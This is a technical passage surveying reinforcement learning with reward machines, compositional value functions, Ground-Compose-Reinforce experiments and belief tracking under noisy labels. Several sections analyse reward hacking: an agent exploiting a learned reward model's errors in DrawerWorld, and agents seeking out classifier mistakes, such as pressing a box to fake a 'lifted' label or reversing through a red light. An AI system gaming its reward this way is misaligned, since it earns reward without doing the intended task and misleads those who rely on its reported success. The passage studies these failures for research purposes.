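Taking the maximum over edges makes this worse. The edge for touching a triangle has a negative value, so it is never the maximum, and the estimate does not reflect the danger. The estimate can even draw the agent toward a triangle. If the nearest red object is a triangle two steps away and the red circle is six steps away, the minimum rule gives red ∧ ¬triangle a value of 0.941, since "red" is two steps away and "not a triangle" is true nearly everywhere. Following that estimate would lead the agent to the red triangle, which it must avoid. The agent has to learn to avoid triangles from the machine's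 penalty of −1, which is feasible in the grid because random moves often run into them.

### Why a faulty estimate can still be safe to use

An agent that simply collected these estimates as rewards could learn to hover wherever they are highest. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by paying for changes. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, the agent receives at each step the extra reward

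$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', u') - \Phi(s, u)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = \gamma^T \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is $-\Phi_0$ whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change how the policies rank, so a bad potential cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal, although it can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, stress that this guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, and rely on it to train a potential from the error-prone judgements of a small, cheap vision-language model.

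A valid potential can appear to reward failure. In an example from Camacho and colleagues, an agent must take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and the potential is the negative of the machine state's value. An agent that steps on a decoration before finding the coffee earns an extra 0.9. This doesn't favor failure, because the extra rewards add up to exactly 0.9 on every route to the end of an episode, including the successful ones, and only success earns the task's own reward of 1.

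Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses the combined estimate as its potential. Li and colleagues left the discount on the next potential out of the standard formula, so the agent gets a reward of $\lambda(V' - V)$, where $V$ and $V'$ are the estimates before and after the step and $\lambda$ is a weight. They acknowledge that this loses some of the theory's convergence properties, but report that their formula did significantly better than the standard one in all cases.

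They don't explain why, but a small calculation suggests a reason. Take $\gamma = 0.97$ and an agent five steps from an object that pays 1, with a perfect potential of $0.97^5 = 0.859$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| Agent's move | Standard shaping | Without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 0 | +0.027 |
| Stays in place | −0.026 | 0 |
| One step further away | −0.051 | −0.026 |

The standard version ranks the moves correctly, but it gives zero reward for perfect progress and a negative reward for everything else. Removing the discount makes the reward for progress positive.

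In the robot experiments, the primitive value functions used a discount of 0.9975, but the policy learned with 0.99. An ideal step towards a box raises the potential by about 0.25%, but the standard formula would have taken off 1%, penalizing the agent for every good move.

The drawback of the change is that the extra rewards no longer cancel. An agent one step from the end of the last stage has a potential of 0.97. If it finishes, it earns the reward of 1 and loses the potential, a net gain of 0.03. Under standard shaping, an agent that waits forever loses a total of 0.97, so finishing is better by 1, as in the original task. Without the discount, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so finishing is better by only 0.03. If the network overestimated that potential and put it slightly above 1, the agent would do better to wait. Müller and Kudenko guard against a similar problem by capping their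 potential at 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

### Composing behaviour directly

Li and colleagues' agent still has to practise each new task, because its composed values only guide learning. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand use composed values to choose actions directly, so their agent can attempt a new task without practising it first. Any error in the composition then becomes an error in behaviour, and the method needs stronger assumptions to rule out such errors.

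*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) identifies why taking the minimum of two ordinary value functions fails. An ordinary value function describes only the nearest goal. If the nearest red object is a circle, the function for "red" holds no information about a red triangle further away. The paper's agent therefore learns an extended value function, which has a separate value for each goal and includes a heavy penalty for ending up at a different one. To compose two tasks, the agent takes the minimum of their values for each goal, then picks the best goal.

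The red triangle example shows the difference, with rewards similar to those in their experiments: each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching one of the task's desired goals gives 2, and reaching any other goal gives −0.1.

| Goal | Steps away | Value for "red" | Value for "triangle" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green triangle | 1 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Red circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
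| Red triangle | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The highest minimum is 1.4, the true value of going to the red triangle. Ordinary value functions would keep only the best entry in each column, 1.8 and 1.9. The minimum of those two is 1.8, which is not the value of going to any red triangle.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman prove that "and", "or" and "not" all give optimal policies in this way, under these assumptions:

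- All tasks share the same states, actions and rules for how the environment changes.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The tasks differ only in the rewards at a shared set of goal states, which end the episode.
- Each goal pays one of just two possible rewards. The full algebra needs this, but the composition of values does not.

They also report that breaking these assumptions did little harm in additional experiments, where the composed policies remained optimal or very close to it.

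Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that under the algebra's assumptions, two learned functions are enough for every task, one for a task in which all goals are desirable and one for a task in which none are. For each goal, the agent copies the value from the first function if that goal is desirable in the task and from the second if it isn't. "Red and triangle" then means the intersection of two sets of goals. The original method learned additional functions, whose number grew logarithmically with the number of goals, but these are redundant.

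This simplicity is lost when outcomes are uncertain. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct environments with $n$ goals in which each of the $2^n - 1$ possible sets of desired goals has a different best action, so no small collection of values can produce all the optimal policies. In a maze of 16 rooms where the agent sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, the composed policies were close to optimal when slips were rare and got worse as slips became more common.

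Li and colleagues' grid would suit the Boolean task algebra well. Its six objects could serve as the goals, and six value functions, one per object, would give the exact value of reaching any combination of colours and shapes. Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns ten functions. DrawerWorld would be a poor fit, because treating each combination of its eleven propositions as a goal would give up to 2,048 goals, and because the arm can fail to grip an object. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of this line of work is that it needs a finite, predetermined set of goals.

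### Adding sequences and language

The algebra handles tasks with one goal, such as picking up a red object that is not a ball. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends it to sequences of goals. The agent first learns a skill for each proposition. For a new task, a program runs value iteration over the reward machine, much as Li and colleagues do, and picks the best edge leaving each machine state. It then composes the skills to satisfy that edge's formula without triggering any edge that leads to failure.

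This deals with the risk that Li and colleagues' estimate leaves out. The skills record whether certain propositions have changed along the way, such as whether the agent has entered a blue region. "Reach the button without entering a blue region" is therefore a different goal from "reach the button", with its own value. However, the set of goals is larger, because each goal combines propositions with a record of broken constraints.

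Skill Machines assume that someone supplies a correct labelling function, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the agent can satisfy every edge's formula from any state. The last assumption would fail in DrawerWorld if the arm threw a box off the table. If all three hold, the agent is guaranteed to complete the task without breaking its constraints, but it may take a longer route than necessary because it plans each stage without considering the next. For example, when taking coffee to the office, it might use the nearest machine even if one beside the office would make the whole trip shorter.

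In a small simulated office, the agent practised 11 skills for 100,000 steps and then carried out four tasks almost optimally with no further training. In the hardest task, it had to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while there were people in the office, and then patrol four rooms. Ordinary Q-learning never learned that task. In a game with image observations, the learned skills were imperfect, and small errors sometimes added up to failure on the hardest tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest further reinforcement learning when the composed behaviour is not good enough, which brings the method closer to Ground-Compose-Reinforce.

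CERLLA adds a language model that translates instructions into combinations of learned behaviours. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) tests it in a version of BabyAI with 18 kinds of object, one for each combination of three shapes and six colours. The agent learns nine extended value functions, one per colour or shape, in 19 million steps of practice. The language model receives only the labels "Symbol_0" to "Symbol_8" for these functions, so it has to infer which one means "red", for example.

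For each instruction, the language model proposes ten Boolean expressions, and the agent tries each in 100 episodes. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, the program stores it with the instruction as an example for later prompts. When two expressions work for the same instruction, the program keeps the shorter one.

On 162 tasks, CERLLA reached a success rate of 92%, matching an agent given the correct expressions. An end-to-end learner reached 80% with the same number of steps, even though Cohen and colleagues included the 19 million practice steps in CERLLA's total. In all 162 tasks, the agent has to pick up a single object, so they involve no sequences or lasting prohibitions. CERLLA also needs the simulator to report whether each trial succeeded, while Li and colleagues' agent relies only on its own labels.

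## Ground-Compose-Reinforce tested against end-to-end learners

A Ground-Compose-Reinforce agent computes its own rewards, so it can get high rewards during training without having learned the task. Li and colleagues therefore scored every finished policy with the true labelling function. They ran each method's whole training process five times and averaged the undiscounted return over 100 test episodes per run in the grid environment, GeoGrid, and 20 per run in DrawerWorld.

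The comparison uses seven tasks that call for behaviour the recorded data rarely or never contain. For each task, the table gives the return that the recorded trajectories would have earned and the number of steps for which an agent could then practise.

| Task | Instruction | Average in data | Best in data | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Go to the red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.04 | 1 | 2.5 million |
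| Loop | Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 4 million |
| Logic | Visit all six objects, reds before blues and blues before greens | 0.00 | 1 | 15 million |
| Safety | Go to red, then blue, then green, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 10 million |
| Hold-Red-Box | Lift the red box and hold it as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 15 million |
| Pickup-Each-Box | Lift the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 0 | 15 million |
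| Show-Green-Box | Lift the green box, first opening its drawer if that is closed | 0.22 | 1 | 20 million |

The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task, except in Loop, where it receives 1 for every round, and Hold-Red-Box, where it receives 1 for every step that the arm holds the box. In Safety, it loses 1 for touching a triangle. Pickup-Each-Box is the clearest test of whether the agent can generalize beyond its data, because no recorded trajectory earns any reward on it.

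### The baselines and ablations

Li and colleagues compared their method with three end-to-end learners, all trained on the same recorded trajectories. Each has a recurrent network in place of the reward machine.

LTL-conditioned behaviour cloning is a single policy that takes a formula as input. Li and colleagues labelled each recorded trajectory with a formula that it satisfies, then trained the network to reproduce the recorded actions by minimising

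$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \varphi)\big]$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and $\varphi$ is the formula. To test the policy, they gave it a formula for each of the seven tasks.

For every test task in its environment, the bespoke reward model uses the history to predict the reward, the value, and whether the episode should end. Li and colleagues computed its training targets from the true labels and each task's reward machine. An agent then trained on the predicted rewards for as many steps as the Ground-Compose-Reinforce agent, with the predicted values as its shaping potential.

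For each test task, bespoke behaviour cloning copies the recorded trajectories that earned a positive return on that task. Both bespoke methods had an advantage over Ground-Compose-Reinforce because Li and colleagues built them with advance knowledge of the test tasks, while Ground-Compose-Reinforce learned its symbols without it.

Li and colleagues also ran two ablations, versions of their method with a part removed. One has no reward shaping, and the other has only the machine-state shaping of Camacho and colleagues, which rewards completed stages.

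### Results

| Task | Full method | LTL cloning | Bespoke reward model | Bespoke cloning | No shaping | Machine-state shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Loop | 5.36 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.68 | 5.27 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.14 | −0.85 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Hold-Red-Box | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
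| Pickup-Each-Box | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full method's scores are impressive regardless of how strong the baselines are. On Pickup-Each-Box, the agent lifted all three boxes in the right order in all 100 test episodes, although its training data contained no example of this. On Loop and Hold-Red-Box, its average score was about twice that of the best recorded trajectory. These results support the claim that an agent can learn a new task from a reward machine, a limited set of labelled trajectories and its own practice.

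The exception is Show-Green-Box, where the agent succeeded in 61% of episodes despite training longer than on any other task. Li and colleagues do not explain the failures. In their learning curves, the agent's self-generated reward on this task also stays below 1, which means the agent failed at least some episodes by its own measure, so false labels cannot account for all the failures.

The ablations show that shaping matters for different reasons in the two environments. In the grid, machine-state shaping alone did almost as well as the full method. Adding the primitive value functions improved results by 0.09 on Loop, 0.03 on Safety and nothing elsewhere. Removing all shaping cut the result on Logic from 0.94 to zero, presumably because an agent moving at random almost never visits six objects in an allowed order. Parac and Ardon later found something similar in their own version of the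 grid, where estimates of progress towards the next transition could speed up early learning on some tasks but not on Logic or Safety. They attribute the lack of improvement on those two tasks to the minimum rule overestimating progress.

In DrawerWorld, both ablations scored zero on every task. Their rewards were as faithful to the task as the full method's, but without the primitive value functions, the agents never encountered a reward.

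### Why the reward model failed

The bespoke reward model is the most informative baseline because its agent practised as much as the full method's agent. This baseline failed in different ways in the two environments.

In the grid, it predicted rewards close to zero on every task except Safety. Li and colleagues suggest that successes were too rare in the data, and the counts support this. About 4% of the 5,000 trajectories complete Sequence, and each earns its reward at a single step. Only about 200 of the 500,000 steps are therefore rewarded, so a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0004. The labelling function is much easier to learn because composition replaces one rare event with several common ones. For example, an agent moving at random stands on a red object about once every 32 steps.

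The Safety results support this explanation. Random trajectories had an average return of −0.84, so at least 84% of them touched a triangle, which gave the reward model more than 4,000 examples of the penalty. The agent trained with that model scored −0.14, so it had evidently learned to avoid triangles most of the time. It had not learned to visit the three colours, for which the data contain few examples.

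In DrawerWorld, the agent collected high rewards from the learned model while its true return stayed near zero. This is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. To see how it can happen, write the model's prediction as the true reward plus an error, $\hat{r}_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t$. The agent maximises

$$\sum_t \hat{r}_t = \sum_t r_t + \sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

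Leaving out discounting, the total reward the agent is trained on is the sum of the true rewards plus the sum of the reward model's errors. An arm that has not learned to lift a box earns a true reward of zero whatever it does, so training can only increase the sum of the errors, and the agent ends up seeking out the model's mistakes.

Those mistakes need not be large. The plots of the reward model's returns extend to 8 on Pickup-Each-Box and 10 on Show-Green-Box, although no policy can earn more than 1 on either. DrawerWorld episodes can last more than 1,500 steps, as the score on Hold-Red-Box shows, and an error of 0.005 per step adds up to 8 over 1,600 steps. Training would barely penalize such an error, since every correct answer for Pickup-Each-Box was zero.

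Researchers have found the same weakness in learned rewards more generally. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call it an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low error on its data but the policy trained with it falls far short of the best one. This happens mainly because the policy changes which situations occur, so the agent leaves the region where the data kept the reward model accurate. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error does guarantee a good policy, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of how developers train language models on people's preferences, describes the same process in that setting, where optimisation concentrates on outputs whose reward the reward model overestimates, even if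 the reward model is accurate on average.

Training a new policy from scratch makes this worse, because the policy's early behaviour may look nothing like the data. McKinney, Duan and colleagues demonstrated such failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* when they reused learned reward models to train randomly initialised policies. The bespoke reward model faced the same situation, because its data came from a person operating the arm, while the new agent began by moving the arm at random.

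Ground-Compose-Reinforce also relies on a learned network in unfamiliar states, but the reward machine limits how much reward the network's errors can produce. In Pickup-Each-Box, the total reward is at most 1, and the agent receives it only after the labels for "red box lifted", "blue box lifted" and "green box lifted" have turned true in that order. A small constant error produces no reward, because a label has to cross the threshold from false to true. Hold-Red-Box is less protected against errors, since a false "lifted" label could produce reward at every step. The true score of 1,538 shows that the agent still learned to hold the box.

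### What cloning could have learned

The cloning baselines tell us much less. In the grid, they copied an agent that moved at random, so even a perfect copy would move almost at random. Bayes' rule shows how little the formula can help:

$$\pi(a \mid h, \varphi) = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{P(\varphi \mid h, a)}{P(\varphi \mid h)}$$

Here $\frac{1}{4}$ is the chance that the random agent picks each of its four moves, and $P(\varphi \mid h, a)$ is the chance that a trajectory with history $h$ and next move $a$ gets the label $\varphi$. Suppose a step to the left gives a 44% chance of the label and each other step gives 40%. The average is 41%, so the ideal cloned policy goes left with probability $0.25 \times 44/41 = 27\%$ instead of 25%. A single step rarely makes much difference to whether a long random walk gets the label, so the policy learns only a slight preference for the right direction.

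The scores fit this calculation. The LTL-conditioned policy earned 0.04 on Sequence and −0.84 on Safety, exactly the averages of the random data, and bespoke cloning came within 0.01 of both. Any method that only imitates this data would have done about as badly, so these results don't show whether a policy can learn to follow formulas from good demonstrations.

DrawerWorld is a better test, because a person operated the arm with a purpose. About 77 of the 350 trajectories complete Show-Green-Box, yet bespoke cloning failed in all 100 test episodes. Too little training may be one reason. Li and colleagues trained this network for four passes through the data, in batches of 50 whole trajectories, so it received at most 28 updates if each batch produced one. They chose the number of passes using a held-out tenth of the trajectories, but a network that predicts recorded actions fairly well can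 still fail when small errors carry the arm into positions that the operator never visited.

In the printed network designs, the cloned robot policies take 39 numbers as input at each step, while the policies trained by reinforcement learning take all 78 numbers of the observation. Li and colleagues do not explain why. The LTL-conditioned policy, which had the same 39 inputs but 87 passes through the data, also scored zero on every robot task, so more training alone would probably not have been enough.

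More fundamentally, neither cloned policy could practise, while the other agents had up to 20 million steps to correct their mistakes. The gap between 0 and 1.00 on Pickup-Each-Box therefore combines the effects of composition and practice. The comparison is still defensible, because a cloned policy has no reward to practise on, and Ground-Compose-Reinforce is meant to supply one without a simulator's help. However, the "limited data" in the paper's title covers only the labelled trajectories, not the practice steps. At ten steps per second, 15 million steps on a real robot would take more than 17 days without a break.

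### Errors in the LTL formulas

The LTL-conditioned policy also received two faulty instructions. The formula for Safety cannot be satisfied because it both requires and forbids triangles, and the formula for Logic accepts one red object when the task requires both.

Hold-Red-Box has a similar problem. Its formula, G F RedBoxLifted, requires the arm to lift the box again and again but doesn't require it to keep holding the box, so an arm that lifts and drops the box forever would satisfy it.

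The formula for Show-Green-Box is needlessly complicated, because it is equivalent to "eventually lift the green box". For a box in the first drawer, it contains the condition F(Drawer1Open U GreenBoxLifted), apparently meant to say that the drawer is open until the arm lifts the box. But "until" is already true at the step where its second part holds, so this condition is equivalent to F GreenBoxLifted, and whether the drawer is open has no effect. The rest of the formula covers three cases (the box starts in the first drawer, in the second or in neither), one of which always applies.

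This simplification makes little difference to the task, since the arm can hardly lift a box out of a closed drawer, but without it the network had to interpret a long formula with nested negations instead of a short one. Li and colleagues had generated the training formulas from five templates: visiting places, two kinds of ordered visits, patrolling, and avoiding something throughout. Each trajectory received a formula from only one template. F GreenBoxLifted fits the template for visits, but the policy had not been trained on anything like the printed formula. It also had not been trained on a sequence combined with a prohibition, which even a correct formula for Safety would need.

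In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues wrote that each formula "approximately aligns" with its task. The published version leaves out "approximately".

Better formulas would probably not have changed the ranking. Even with correct formulas, the LTL-conditioned policy scored 0.04 on Sequence and 0 on Pickup-Each-Box. The two bespoke baselines do not use formulas. Li and colleagues trained them on rewards from the reward machines, so the comparison with the reward model is unaffected. However, the LTL-conditioned policy's scores on Safety and Logic are not evidence that end-to-end learners misunderstand complex instructions.

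### Equal practice and a pretrained model

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that "non-compositional approaches fail". Their experiments support this for small networks trained from scratch on one set of trajectories per environment. The bespoke cloning network for the grid has about 1.3 million adjustable weights, more than the labelling function and primitive value functions combined, so the baselines did not fail because they were smaller than the proposed method. But Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so it is unknown how many trajectories an end-to-end learner would need to catch up. They also did not test any pretrained model, and both environments give the agent clean data instead of camera images.

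Parac and Ardon ran a comparison that removes several of these objections. They rendered the grid as ordinary pictures and recorded 1,000 new episodes. In each episode, the agent pursued one of the four tasks, taking a step along the shortest route 70% of the time and a random step otherwise. Every method then learned from these episodes without further interaction.

Three of the methods used Gemma-4-31B, a pretrained vision-language model, to compute rewards for the same offline reinforcement learning algorithm. One gave the model the whole instruction and asked it to estimate progress from shuffled frames. Another gave it the whole instruction and asked only whether the agent had completed the task. The third, RM-VLM, asked it about one proposition at a time and used a reward machine to compute the reward. The fourth method, behaviour cloning, copied the recorded actions. The table gives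 success rates over five runs, except for Loop, where it gives completed rounds relative to an agent with true labels.

| Task | Cloning | Whole-task progress | Whole-task success | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Cloning was again at a disadvantage because it imitated a mixture of four tasks, so its policy would often do the wrong one. The two whole-task rewards are the fairer comparison. They used the same pretrained model, data and learning algorithm as the composed reward, but still scored far lower.

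The gap also appeared with a simulated robot arm that the agent saw through a camera. RM-VLM opened both a drawer and a window in 98% of episodes, compared with 73% for the better whole-task reward. On three longer tasks, such as putting a cube in the drawer and opening the window, RM-VLM succeeded in between 53% and 87% of episodes, while no other method exceeded 10%.

RM-VLM had two advantages. First, Parac and Ardon trained its policies with reward machines and propositions written by experts, although they found separately that a language model generated equivalent machines in 114 of 120 attempts. Second, in the grid, the reward machine kept track of completed stages for RM-VLM, while the other methods had to learn what to remember. This matters less for the robot, because the picture shows whether the drawer is open, and the gap was still large there.

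To find out why whole-task scoring fails, Parac and Ardon had the vision-language model estimate progress on 200 recordings of perfect behaviour in the grid. They measured how well the estimates matched the true order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. For "reach a red object or a triangle", the model scored 0.93 with the whole instruction and 0.94 when they asked about each part separately and took the maximum, so breaking up the logic made almost no difference. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", it scored only 0.54 with the whole instruction. The score rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split each recording at the moment the agent reached the triangle. The pretrained model lacked a record of what the agent had already done, which a machine state provides.

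Parac and Ardon also trained Ground-Compose-Reinforce on the rendered grid for 10 million steps. On every task, versions that took their labels from the vision-language model did as well as versions that learned from true labels. This suggests that the method does not depend on the 8 × 8 × 6 array, although the vision test was easy. The objects appeared in only ten fixed layouts and the agent could occupy 64 squares, so there were at most 640 different pictures to learn.

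The two studies give strong evidence that composition works better than small networks and than whole-task rewards from one mid-sized vision-language model. Neither study included a vision-language-action model pretrained on large collections of robot data, so we don't know from these experiments how composition compares with a large pretrained policy.

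## When symbols are read wrongly: label errors and their effect on reward

A reward machine computes faithful rewards only if it receives the right labels, and learned classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly outputs "red" on 1% of the steps when the agent is somewhere else, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false "red" in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

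This comes to about 40% over 50 steps and 63% over 100.

### How a single error persists

In the grid, the first false "red" moves the machine from $u_0$ (red is next) to $u_1$ (blue is next). No edge leads back to $u_0$, so the machine state stays wrong even if every later label is correct. An agent that then visits blue and green collects the full reward without reaching a red object. If the reward depended only on the latest observation, the same mistake would affect the reward for only one step.

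Some tasks allow edges that undo progress. Suppose a machine moves to "open" when the label for an open drawer turns true, and back to "closed" when the label turns false. Its state always matches the latest label, so with a 1% error rate it is wrong on 1% of steps, however long the episode lasts. A terminal state can't have such an edge because the episode ends there, so one false label at the last stage ends the episode with a reward the agent hasn't earned.

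Missed events do the most harm when a proposition is true only briefly. If the classifier fails to detect at one step that the arm is holding a box, it will probably detect it at the next. But an agent may cross a forbidden triangle in a single step, and if the classifier misses that step, the machine never records the violation.

Parac and Ardon measured the effect of label errors in their version of the grid by flipping each true label with a fixed probability. At a probability of 2%, the machine state became wrong in 46% of episodes on Logic, the task of visiting all six objects in colour order. The agent's success rate fell from 98% to 55%, almost exactly the share of episodes in which the machine state stayed correct (54%).

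### Mistakes that an agent can seek out

Randomly flipped labels do harm, but the agent's actions can't make them more likely. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same kind of image every time, and an agent can learn to produce that kind of image.

Suppose a classifier outputs "red box lifted" whenever the gripper presses against the side of the box. Pressing takes 20 steps and a real lift takes 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent estimates its return as $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ for pressing and $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ for lifting, so training favours pressing. Ground-Compose-Reinforce could not correct this, because Li and colleagues treat the predicted labels as true and give the agent no other reward.

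High average accuracy gives little protection against label errors. A classifier that misreads one state in a thousand is 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen states, but an agent that learns to go to that state will trigger the error in every episode. The learned reward model in DrawerWorld failed in much the same way.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes agents acting on misread symbols. In one environment, a simulated car has to collect a package and bring it home without running a red light. Its camera faces forward, so the car can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so the classifier's best guess is that there was no violation. The agent learned to reverse through the intersection, even when the light was red.

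These agents received the true reward during training, including a penalty for running the light, so they were not exploiting a reward they had generated themselves. The penalty came only when the car returned home, and the tracked machine state did not record the violation. A self-generated reward would probably be worse, because the same wrong label would also remove the penalty.

A true reward can also teach an agent to avoid observations that the classifier is unsure about. In another environment, a robot had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the classifier was least certain when the robot stood at the maximum distance that counted as touching. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that their agents coped by moving closer to the pillar.

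### Keeping a belief instead of a single state

The main remedy is to track a belief, which assigns a probability to every machine state, instead of committing to one state. Li, Chen and colleagues developed this idea for deep reinforcement learning, and Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, used it when the machine itself is unknown. Umili and colleagues used a similar calculation in the probabilistic machines they trained to learn symbols from rewards.

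The calculation starts by asking how far to trust a label. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. A sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine when the sensor fires is

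$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} = 0.65$$

The figure is so low because empty squares are far more common, and even a 1% error rate across them produces many false alarms. For a location that occupies only one square, most of the same sensor's detections would be false.

Now take a machine with two states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and no edge back. If $b$ is the probability of "has coffee" and $p$ is the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine now, the new belief is

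$$b' = b + (1 - b)\,p$$

The agent starts with $b = 0$. When the sensor first fires, $b$ rises to 0.65. If the sensor does not fire on the next step, $p$ is 0.0002 and $b$ barely changes. If it fires again on another square, $b$ rises to $0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.88$. A policy that receives $b$ as an input can learn to visit a second coffee machine before going to the office, which a policy that receives only "has coffee" has no reason to do.

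This update treats every reading as independent evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar. If the robot gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there $k$ times raises its belief that it has obtained gold to $1 - 0.7^k$, or 97% after ten digs. The true probability is still 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold.

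The paper compares three ways of tracking the machine state. The first takes the most likely label as true, the second uses the update above, and the third trains a network to predict the machine state from the whole history.

| Environment | Most likely label | Independent updates | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs up pyrite at one square and leaves | Digs repeatedly at the same squares | Digs at several squares |
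| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen chores | Enters and does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can't check from outside. Independent updates count that chance again at every step, so after ten steps the agent's belief that a given chore is done reaches 98%. Taking the most likely label works here only because that label happens to be "not done".

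In every environment, predicting the machine state from the history worked nearly as well as having the true labels. However, this requires training a network on the true states of one particular machine, so a new task needs a new network. This gives up the main advantage of grounding symbols, which is that they can be grounded once and reused.

Parac and colleagues' method also learns the reward machine. It draws several possible label sequences from each uncertain episode, and a logic program searches for a machine that explains most of them, giving less weight to the doubtful ones. When an episode ends in a way that the current machine doesn't predict, the program learns a new one. The agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than agents with recurrent networks. The method tolerates bad labels partly because the agent always receives a correct signal of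 whether it has succeeded or failed.

### RM-VLM: adding physical knowledge to the belief

Li, Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could label images of the traffic-light world almost as well as a network trained for the purpose. RM-VLM builds on both ideas, a pretrained labeller and a belief over machine states. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes the shared propositions and the reward machines, part by part, with the help of notes on the environment's physical constraints.
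2. A vision-language model labels recorded images, one proposition at a time. In the grid and robot environments, each query includes one picture in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false.
3. A small network learns to reproduce these labels, since querying the large model at every step would cost too much.
4. The labels update a belief over machine states, which the policy receives along with the image.
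5. The reward at each step is the change in the total reward that the machine is expected to have paid so far.

Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B as both the language model and the vision-language model. The belief in step 4 combines the machine with two other kinds of knowledge:

$$b_t(u') \propto \sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, \omega) = u']\; P(\hat{\omega} \mid \omega)$$

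$\omega$ is the true label and $\hat{\omega}$ is the classifier's output. $P(\omega \mid u)$ is the probability of each true label in machine state $u$, which the language model can estimate from the physical constraints. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the label takes the machine from $u$ to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. $P(\hat{\omega} \mid \omega)$ comes from the classifier's measured error rates.

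For example, suppose a drawer starts closed and has a 0.5% chance of changing at any step. The classifier outputs "open" 90% of the time when the drawer is open and 5% of the time when it is closed. After one "open", the probability that the drawer really is open is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.05} = 0.08$$

Repeating the calculation for later steps gives:

| Classifier's outputs so far | Probability that the drawer is open |
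|---|---|
| Open | 8% |
| Open, closed | 1% |
| Open, open | 63% |
| Open, open, open | 97% |

An isolated false alarm now has little effect, and the next correct label removes most of it. The reward follows the belief, so if the machine gives a reward of 1 for opening the drawer and −1 for closing it again, the agent gains 0.08 from the false alarm and loses 0.07 on the next step. Over a whole episode, these changes add up to the agent's final estimate of the reward it has earned, so it gains nothing from a false alarm that later labels correct.

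Knowing which propositions occur together helps even when a machine has no edge back to an earlier state. Every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so "red" without a shape is probably an error. In an example from Parac and Ardon with the same error rates, the probability that the agent has reached a red object is 6% when the output is "red" alone and 84% when it is "red, circle".

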